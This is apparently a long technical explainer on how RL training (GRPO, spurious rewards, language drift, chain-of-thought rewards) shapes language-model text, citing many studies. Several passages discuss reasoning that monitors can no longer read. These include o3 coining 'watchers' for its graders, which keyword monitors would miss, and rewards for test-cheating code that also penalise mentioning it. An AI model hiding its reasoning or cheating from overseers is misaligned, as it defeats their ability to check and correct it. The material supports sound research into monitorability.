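|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (start) | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 62.5% |
| 56% | 0.387 | 0.145 | 0.024 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 96% |

At the KL optimum, the last column would stay at 62.5%. Under the plain policy gradient, B and C both end up rarer than they were at the start, even though they earned full reward every time. A real model's replies share parameters, so the numbers would differ, but the reward would not correct the imbalance.

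Random sampling can also make one correct reply more common than another. Suppose two correct replies are equally likely, and a group contains eight correct rollouts along with some wrong ones. The eight split evenly only 27% of the time. Otherwise, one reply gets reinforced more, becomes more likely and tends to appear more often in the next group. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares this to a Pólya urn, where one draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so early draws have a lasting effect on the mix. In the paper's simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO concentrated on whichever was most likely at the start. When all three were equally likely at first, it still collapsed onto an arbitrary one.

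Lochab and colleagues also argue that a correct reply can't recover once its probability is far below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of rollouts in a group, because it almost never appears. This claim is too strong for early training. Lowering the probability of a common wrong reply raises the probability of all the others, including those missing from the group, which is why C gains a little at first in the table. Once most rollouts are correct, there is much less probability to redistribute, and a rare reply is more likely to lose probability to common correct ones.

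### What the loss of variety costs

Losing B and C does no harm on this prompt, because A is always right, but it can hurt on other prompts where the favoured approach fails, as in the earlier example of algebra and diagrams.

Lochab and colleagues tested a remedy called UCPO, which keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to correct replies but shifts part of it towards the ones the model was less likely to write. Suppose a group of eight contains one copy of A, one copy of C and six wrong replies. GRPO gives A and C an advantage of 1.73 each. If UCPO redistributes half of the total in inverse proportion to probability, A gets 1.02 and C gets 2.44.

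They trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems with each method and averaged the scores over five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO uses the same reward as GRPO, so its gains at 64 attempts show that some of the loss of variety under GRPO comes from how the algorithm handles ties. On average, 18.2% of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem under GRPO, compared with 21.5% under UCPO. Adding a general bonus for randomness lowered the share to 15.4%. Such a bonus applies to all replies, so it can spread probability over wrong answers or small variations in wording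 without producing more ways to solve the problem.

UCPO's optimum gives every correct reply the same probability, so in the toy model it would write the mixed-language reply C a third of the time, up from 2%. Lochab and colleagues justify this even split by proving that, if some correct solutions later stop working, it leaves the most probability on the rest in the worst case. The proof supports keeping several solution methods, but it gives little reason to mix languages within a sentence. Any rule for breaking ties, including an even split, favours some kinds of text over others, and without a rule, reasoning text can drift away from ordinary language.

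### How GRPO made wrong answers longer

Small details of an algorithm can favour one reply over another with the same reward, in ways its designers did not intend. Many versions of GRPO divide each rollout's update by the number of tokens in the rollout. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this favours short replies among the correct ones and long replies among the wrong ones.

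If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. Each of its tokens gets a weight of −0.0058 if the rollout is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Both wrong replies earn the same reward, yet the algorithm discourages the tokens of the short one ten times as strongly. If both replies were correct, it would instead encourage the tokens of the short one ten times as strongly.

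This affects how to interpret the steady growth in reply length when DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that went through RL without any SFT first. Many people took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason and check its work. Liu and colleagues trained the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Replies got longer under both methods while the reward was rising, so some of the growth probably helped. Under GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this later growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

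Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Later work disagrees about how large the effect is. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is fairly small in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong rollouts roughly balance. It is larger in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole replies instead of single tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes much of the extra length to wrong replies, because a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong replies than when it used only correct ones. The two accounts are compatible if the effect depends on a model's accuracy, with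 replies getting longer when the model is usually wrong and shorter when it is usually right.

### Training on random rewards

If a coin flip decides each reward, every reply to every prompt has the same expected reward, so the reward contains no information about what to write. One would expect training on it to achieve nothing or to damage the model.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained on a lot of mathematics. They ran GRPO for 300 steps with each of five rewards and tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

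| Reward | A reply earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Because the reward was random, penalised replies were as likely to be correct as rewarded ones, so the effects of rewarding and penalising correct replies cancel on average. The gain therefore can't be explained just by the fact that many rewarded replies happened to be correct.

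Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code, which it couldn't run. Before training, 65% of its replies to MATH-500 included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Forcing the untrained model to start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%, so the habit does help. The same opening made Llama models much worse, and random rewards generally didn't help Llama or OLMo models in these experiments.

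Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of habits by meaningless rewards to clipping, which lets a likely token gain more probability within a batch than an unlikely one. Random increases and decreases in probability then no longer cancel exactly, and the choices that the model already favours become more likely. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though the results varied widely between runs and some runs improved by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but presented clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

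Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the ordinary random pushes are at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because random pushes partly cancel over many steps, while small pushes always in the same direction add up.

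Clipping had a clearer effect on variety. When rewards were random, the model's choice of tokens became more predictable with clipping and less predictable without it. So an algorithm can reduce variety even when the reward contains no information.

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Without clipping, a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training broke down at around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved much less. In their mathematical analysis, replacing correct rewards with random ones loses less useful signal when most replies are already correct, because there is less to learn from contrasting them with wrong ones. This explains why random rewards would hold a strong model back less, but not why the model improves.

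Some of the gain may come from memorised test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Chen and colleagues see their Llama result as evidence against this explanation, but they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in that model's base and its teacher. The gains were also smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. On that test, rewards other than ground truth changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

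The low starting score is another reason for caution. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the pre-RL scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results and found discrepancies. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard template and 69.0% with no template. The random-reward model reached about 70.8%, so most of its improvement could have come from undoing the effect of an unsuitable template, though the comparison is rough because the evaluation settings differ. Training with correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, well beyond what a change of format explains.

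*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separated the effect of the prompt from that of the questions by training an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When these came with an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. The questions contained nothing to memorise, so the instruction must have prompted useful behaviour that the updates then strengthened. The experiment also shows that random rewards can help some OLMo models.

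Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, and there may be more than one. But in every version of the experiment, the improvement came from something other than the reward. A rise in accuracy during RL is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless the researchers also train with a random reward and test several families of models. Qwen models are particularly risky for testing a new reward, since almost any reward seems to improve them.

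### When the reward isn't quite tied

When replies earn exactly the same reward, the outcome depends on the starting odds, the algorithm and luck. If the scorer gives one kind of reply a slightly higher reward, the difference pushes in the same direction in every batch and can make a rare feature common, even if nobody has noticed it. With a KL penalty, the size of the effect follows from the formula for $\pi_\star$. If C earns a reward of 1.1 instead of 1, perhaps because the scorer gives slightly higher rewards for Chinese characters, C's odds against A are multiplied by $e^{0.1/\beta}$.

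| β | Factor | C's probability relative to A's (0.1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | about 2,200 |

Without any penalty, the only optimal policy is to write C every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even if the reward is perfectly accurate, because the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, however slightly that text outscores the others.

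OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what appears to be a case of this in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in its replies, and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4. Staff then noticed that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

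The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared rollouts from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for matching the personality tended to be higher for the rollouts with those words. The reward was meant to favor playfulness, but a scorer that judges playfulness can easily give a reply a slightly higher score for mentioning a goblin.

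The reward applied only to prompts with the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Training would have this effect if it raised the logits of these words regardless of the personality. Raising a rare word's logit by a fixed amount multiplies its probability by about the same factor everywhere, so a word that starts out rarer in ordinary replies stays rarer even though its probability grows by about the same proportion.

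SFT then helped the habit persist. OpenAI used some of the model's rollouts as demonstrations for later training, and SFT trains a model to reproduce the proportions in its demonstrations. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

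OpenAI gives good evidence of where the habit was concentrated and which reward favoured it, but weaker evidence of how much each step contributed, because it doesn't report retraining a model without the reward or without the affected demonstrations. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the creature versions scored higher, and it doesn't measure how much higher they scored.

Removing the faulty reward wouldn't be enough to fix a model that already had the habit. If goblins no longer affect the score, replies with and without them earn the same reward, so the reward does nothing to make goblins less likely. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company resorted to adding an instruction for Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin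 obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction tells the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

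## Why reasoning text drifts away from ordinary language

A reward that depends only on the final answer does not constrain how the chain of thought is worded, so the wording can move away from ordinary human language during training. Researchers call this *language drift*. The model may drop its grammar, invent abbreviations or mix languages, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, or it may use a familiar word with a new meaning in text that otherwise looks ordinary. Developers care about drift because they read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to check for deception and cheating.

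SFT corrects small drifts in word choice, while RL without a KL penalty doesn't. Suppose the demonstrations use "so" and "hence" equally often at some point in a solution. If the model comes to write "hence" 60% of the time, the average SFT push on its logit is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, which moves its probability back toward 50%. If both words lead to the right answer equally often, the average push from RL is zero whether the model writes "hence" 60% or 95% of the time. Random pushes still move the probability up or down, and nothing returns it to 50%.

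### Agents that changed what words meant

Researchers saw this drift years before reasoning models existed, when they used RL to train pairs of agents that talk to each other. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, cite negotiating agents from 2017 as an early case. Sullivan and Koller point to reference games from 2020, in which a speaker model has to get a listener model to pick the right object. Both models started from human language, and RL shifted the meanings of their words.

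Jacob and colleagues worked out the simplest version. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and presses a button. Both earn a reward if the button is red for a triangle or blue for a square, and the message itself doesn't affect the reward. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor does what the message says. RL then changes the two in proportion to

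$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \tfrac12, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \theta_I - \tfrac12$$

Suppose the executor starts out obeying 60% of the time, but the instructor names the right button only 30% of the time. The executor earns more by doing the opposite of what it reads, so its probability of obeying, $\theta_E$, falls, and soon the instructor earns more by naming the wrong button. Both probabilities end at zero, so "push red" now means "push blue" and the pair earns the maximum reward. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two starting probabilities add up to less than 1.

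One remedy for drift is to add a second instructor, which plays the game with the colours reversed but talks to the same executor. At first, the two instructors' effects on the executor cancel out. An executor that obeys more than half the time at the start then keeps the ordinary meanings. The method also reduced drift in a real-time strategy game, where the instructor picked from 500 common commands such as "attack with dragon". Every message in that game was well-formed English by design, so a fluency check could not have detected the drift.

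A reasoning model uses the same parameters to write its chain of thought and to read it back when producing the answer. By the argument above, training on many kinds of task should help keep meanings stable, although the proof covers only agents with one parameter each.

### A measure of drift

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

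$P_{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of chains of thought and answers that people would write for the prompt $x$. Nobody can compute it, but the theorems only require that it exists and stays fixed.

This direction of the KL penalises a model for omitting things that people write, which isn't quite the same as penalising it for writing strangely. Suppose people answer the toy prompt "What is 6 × 7?" with A ("The answer is 42.") 50% of the time, B ("42") 40%, C ("答案 is 42.") 1%, D ("The answer is 48.") 8% and E ("I like trains.") 1%.

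| Model | Language drift |
|---|---|
| The starting model, right 32% of the time | 0.82 |
| Nearly always A, every other reply at 0.001 | 2.45 |
| Nearly always C, every other reply at 0.001 | 5.83 |
| Nearly always A, every other reply at 0.000001 | 5.90 |

The last model writes the same correct English sentence almost every time, yet by this measure it has drifted slightly further than the model that nearly always mixes in Chinese. This is because the measure counts both strange wording and loss of variety as drift, and RL often reduces variety without making the wording strange.

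### What the three theorems establish

*Under an answer-only reward, drift has no upper limit.* Sullivan and Koller model an RL run as any series of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls. To prove the theorem, they mix the starting model with a policy that always writes the least human-like chain of thought, followed by the right answer. In the toy example, that chain of thought can be C. A mixture that follows this policy 99% of the time, and the starting model otherwise, has a drift of 5.3. At 99.99%, the drift is 9.9. As the percentage approaches 100, the expected reward rises towards 1 and the drift grows without limit.

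The theorem shows that such runs are compatible with a rising reward. It doesn't show that GRPO would produce such a run, because the definition doesn't include how an algorithm gets from one checkpoint to the next. Sullivan and Koller make clear that RL permits unlimited drift but need not cause any.

*Drift under SFT is bounded.* Assume that the loss on the demonstrations never rises from one checkpoint to the next, and suppose again that 70% of the demonstrations are A and 30% are B. The toy model starts with a loss of 1.82. B contributes −0.3 ln π(B) to the loss, and this term alone would exceed 1.82 if B's probability fell below about 0.2%. B's probability therefore can't fall below that level, and everything else in the demonstrations has a minimum probability for the same reason.

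The demonstrations don't contain replies C, D and E, so they set no minimum on the probability of those replies. If the model stops writing them altogether, its drift is infinite, even though this is ordinary SFT. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the distribution behind the demonstrations gives every possible text some probability. It also requires the loss to keep falling on that whole distribution, so it doesn't cover a run that memorises a small dataset and gets worse on everything else.

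Even where the assumptions hold, the limit can be too large to be useful. Its formula includes the largest ratio, over all texts, between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the demonstrations. A 1,000-token text whose tokens are each twice as likely in human language as in the demonstrations has a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The limit also doesn't require the demonstrations to be good English. Sullivan and Koller accept that an SFT run can drift further than an RL run on the same task. In practice, the methods differ more because SFT pulls the model towards the demonstrations, which an answer-only reward does not do, than because the limit is finite.

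A model cannot earn the maximum reward under an answer-only reward if its drift stays below any fixed limit. The best possible policy always gives the right answer, and because people sometimes answer wrongly, that policy has infinite drift. Raising the limit always allows a little more reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers who keep training at the frontier with RLVR will have to accept growing drift.

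This conclusion is much stronger than the theorem. For a single prompt, let $h$ be the probability that a person answers correctly and $q$ the probability that the model does. The drift then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{HL}}\,\|\,\pi) = h\ln\frac{h}{q} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-q} + \text{differences in wording}$$

The wording part compares the model's correct replies with people's correct replies, and its wrong ones with people's wrong ones. It is zero for a model that writes exactly as people do in each case but is right more often. The rest is the least drift that a given accuracy requires:

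| People are right | Drift needed for 99% accuracy | Drift needed for 99.99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 91% of the time | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 3.91 |
| 10% | 3.82 | 7.96 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 9.06 |

These drift figures are totals for a whole reply. For comparison, a model that gives each token of a 1,000-token human text a probability 1% lower than people do has a drift of about 10. Reaching 99% accuracy never requires a drift of more than 4.61, however rarely people solve the problem. A generous cap on drift could therefore leave reward almost unchanged, and the model can get all of the required drift by making fewer mistakes.

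Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model keeps the human chains of thought on a problem people usually get wrong, but answers it correctly, then the reasoning must have changed its meaning. But the model could instead write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce, in the words they would use. A proof that few people could find can still be in plain English. RL may find a strange solution first, but that depends on the algorithm and the task, which the theorem leaves out. Sullivan and Koller didn't test the third theorem, and they say they haven't established how steeply reward rises with drift in practice.

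### The experiment

The theorems don't establish when drift happens. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that it depends on whether the task is new to the model. If the base model already solves a task some of the time, RL can sharpen that behaviour, and the language stays the same. If the model has to find new behaviour, it may also find new ways of writing, because the reward doesn't constrain the wording.

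The experiment used school mathematics problems from GSM8K and three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Because the models were so weak, easy problems could stand in for frontier ones. Each model was trained with SFT on written solutions and, separately, with RL using DAPO. After a search for the best settings, each combination of model and training method was run with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

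| Model | Before training, first answer | Before training, last answer | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

The models have two figures before training, one for the first answer and one for the last, because the base models didn't stop after answering. They went on to invent more questions and answer those too, while the reward counted only the last answer. No question counts toward both of Qwen's figures, so its first or last answer was right 61% of the time. Learning to stop could account for about two-thirds of Qwen's gain from training. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn than when to stop.

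Nobody can compute drift directly, so Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the partial text, without the question, to three small instruction-tuned models. The score was how often these models guessed the trained model's final answer, correct or not. Plotting the score against the cut-off point gives a curve for each method, and the next table shows the area between the two curves. A negative number means the RL-trained model's reasoning was harder to follow.

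| Comparison | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Outside readers, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Other runs as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Other runs as readers, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

A more accurate model may be easier to follow just because its steps make sense, which is why the second row matters. To check this, Sullivan and Koller took the method that had done better on each model and picked an earlier or later checkpoint whose accuracy was closest to the other method's. The gaps for Llama and Gemma didn't shrink, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain them.

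For the last two rows, the readers were the other four runs of the same model trained with the same method. RL-trained Llama and Gemma runs were worse at following each other's text than SFT-trained runs were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RL run drifted in its own direction, so a monitor trained the same way as the model it watches may still misread it. But all the SFT runs learned from the same written solutions, which would make them good readers of each other anyway. The result shows that RL didn't lead the runs to a shared way of writing, but it is weaker evidence that each one developed a private language.

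The evidence that task novelty causes drift comes from three models. Only Qwen already had much of the ability before training, and only its RL reasoning stayed as legible as its SFT reasoning. But Qwen was also the largest model, came from a different developer and ended up far more accurate than the others, so these differences could also explain the result. Matching accuracy between RL and SFT doesn't remove them. Gemma was the weakest model, yet it had a smaller legibility gap between RL and SFT than Llama. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma having too few successful rollouts for RL to change it much. If they are right, drift should be greatest on tasks that are new to the model but that it can sometimes solve.

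Legibility is also an imperfect measure of how human-like the language is. A chain of thought that restates the facts before calculating can score lower at the halfway point than one that calculates immediately, even if both are in good English. The printed examples from the RL runs are quite readable but rather stilted. One Llama run, asked about a dog's grooming that costs $100 before a 30% discount, called the $100 the cost of the dog, subtracted the discount, and gave the right answer of $70. Another wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A Gemma run gave Lily 100 friends instead of 50, then added 20 instead of 70 for Amy, and reached the correct total of 120. In each case, the words or steps did not match what they were supposed to describe, but the reward was the same as for a correct explanation.

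### Strange reasoning in larger models

Some larger models write reasoning that is much harder to read than this. Sullivan and Koller quote a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that was found by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contains fragments such as "Ear illusions" between normal remarks about finishing some code. They also describe *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (Jose, 2025), which found apparent nonsense in the otherwise valid reasoning of frontier models.

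The best evidence that this drift develops during RL comes from checkpoints of a single model. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed the company's reasoning model o3 through part of its RL training for capabilities, before any safety training. In five test scenarios, the early checkpoints rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later checkpoints used them more often, and the words more often referred to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this new use of ordinary English words, which a monitor that searches for "grader" or "reward" would miss.

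Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes the model's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible passages. In an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from RL training, Anthropic found that the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis in a few training environments with long rollouts. In one excerpt, the model strings together abbreviations, arrows and card symbols, apparently to keep track of a card game. The model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person. One would expect this pattern if training constrains only the text that tools and people receive, but it doesn't prove that this is the cause.

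How common such text is depends heavily on the developer. A discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects much of the evidence. Participants cite a figure that o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text does, and more often on science questions than in tests for scheming. They also quote a finding by the evaluator Apollo Research that 0.55% of the tokens in the reasoning of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence.

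One participant argues that o3's strange language is the result of a flawed training process, because nothing from other developers is nearly as strange, even though some of those models are more capable or probably had more RL. A researcher on the o3 study replies that other developers may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable. According to the discussion, Anthropic applied RL directly to the chain of thought in its earlier models, and later models started with SFT on reasoning from those. A readable chain of thought is therefore weak evidence about what an answer-only reward does by itself. But the first participant objects that if hidden countermeasures can explain every readable model, no observation of a finished model could count against the claim that RL causes drift. This makes o3's checkpoints and Sullivan and Koller's controlled runs more informative than finished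 models.

The discussion also gives reasons to doubt that SFT is the safe method. The researcher on the o3 study reports that o3's strangest habit, repeating filler words as in "disclaim disclaim illusions", seems to come largely from the safety training after RL, which included SFT on chains of thought. In the RL checkpoints, words had changed meaning, but there was much less repetition. Participants also suspect that OpenAI trained the early GPT-5 models on o3's reasoning, which would explain their shared vocabulary. This is speculation, but ChatGPT's mentions of goblins seem to have persisted in a similar way.

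### Whether the strange text does useful work

Forcing a model to write plainly could make it less capable if its strange reasoning text is an efficient shorthand, but developers could remove the strangeness with little loss if it is an accident.

Models clearly use some of the illegible text in their reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that when Jose removed the illegible passages from chains of thought, performance fell considerably. In a related test on their own models, they replaced each chain of thought with one of similar length written for a different question. In most of the RL-trained Llama runs, this lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.6 to 0.7, so the answer depended on the text's content. Neither test compares strange wording with plain wording that has the same content, so the models might do just as well with ordinary language.

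Jose's measurements also call for caution. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) notes that Jose relied on an AI judge to identify meaningless text. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant who has used DeepSeek-R1 extensively says that its reasoning is usually easy to read and doubts its illegibility score of 4.30, which is almost as high as R1-Zero's 4.59.

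Other strange text looks useless, but RL can still preserve it if it happens to appear in correct rollouts. For example, one chain of thought quoted in the discussion repeats the same 14-word phrase 14 times before continuing.

Reasoning can also become uninformative without becoming strange. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with an answer-only reward on 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks. They took two measurements before and after training:

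- *Importance*: they cut the chain of thought short at each point and measured how much this changed the model's probability of giving its final answer. A score near zero means that the model had settled on the answer before it started to reason.
- *Sufficiency*: they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same answer.

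Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. In a task about transforming a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate grids, which were apparently unnecessary. On tasks where importance and sufficiency both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. On the other tasks, reasoning improved performance by an average of 18 percentage points.

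These results don't fit well with the idea that learning something new makes language drift. Both scores improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the tasks where the model had learned the most. The two findings may concern different problems, since a vague plan written in good English hasn't drifted in form or meaning. But these results show that rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning text when the model needs that text to get the answer.

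Roytburg and colleagues looked at whether more capable models write less helpful reasoning. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models and gave partial versions to two small models, which tried to finish the problems. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy and eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and its reasoning helped the most, so an accurate model can still write helpful reasoning. Strong models may skip steps that small models need. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RL, because the models differ in size, data and training.

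A further experiment by Yu and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that reasoning can be informative without reducing accuracy. They picked eight tasks on which importance and sufficiency had both fallen almost to zero. They first fine-tuned the model on a few worked explanations by o3-mini, with the final answers left out, and then ran the same RL as before. With no explanations, sufficiency ended below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 explanations, sufficiency reached about 0.65, and the runs with more explanations finished at roughly 50% to 63% accuracy. Adding a reward for importance or sufficiency, without any SFT, also made the reasoning more informative and left accuracy about the same. Uninformative reasoning therefore did not improve accuracy on these tasks, though the models were small, the tasks were short, and the explanations may have taught the models better methods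 as well as clearer writing.

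## What happens when the text itself is penalised or rewarded

Developers who want to influence how a model words its reasoning during RL can add terms to the reward that depend on the text. Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) split the total reward into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{out}}(x, a) + R_{\text{CoT}}(x, z)$$

The first part of the reward, $R_{\text{out}}$, depends only on the prompt and the output, and the second, $R_{\text{CoT}}$, only on the prompt and the chain of thought. Kaufmann and colleagues call the two parts *in conflict* if text that earns a high $R_{\text{CoT}}$ can't describe the reasoning needed for a high $R_{\text{out}}$. A developer would create such a conflict by rewarding code that cheats on its tests while penalising any mention of cheating. They predict that the reasoning then stops reflecting what the model does. A bonus for reasoning in French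 creates no conflict, because one can describe any calculation in French.

In practice, many of these terms act on both the reasoning and the output.

| Constraint | What the training software measures | Text it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Format reward | whether the required markers or answer line are present | the layout of the reply |
| Language reward | the share of words in the right language, or a yes-or-no check | the chain of thought, and sometimes the answer |
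| Length limit or penalty | the number of tokens | the whole reply, which is mostly chain of thought |
| KL penalty | how much likelier each token is under the model than under the reference model | every token, unless the developer excludes some |
| Grader | another model's score | the final answer or the whole reply |

### Format and language rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero received equally weighted rewards for a right answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Under GRPO, a format reward has no further effect once the model has learned the format, because all the rollouts for a prompt then earn the same bonus. The reward therefore does little harm, but it also does nothing to control the text between the markers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), attributes the mixing to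 the base model's training on several languages, especially those two.

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a language reward adds the fraction of the reasoning that is in English. A correct reply with reasoning entirely in English then earns 2, and one with half its reasoning in Chinese earns 1.5, whereas both would earn 1 without the language reward. But a correct reply with reasoning entirely in Chinese still earns 1, the same as a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in English. A language reward can therefore lower accuracy if the model solves more problems when it reasons in another language.

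DeepSeek found that the language reward left the model about as good at mathematics and made it slightly worse at coding. The company accepted this small loss because people preferred the more readable text. Before using the reward, DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, which also made R1 easier to read.

### What it costs to keep a model in one language

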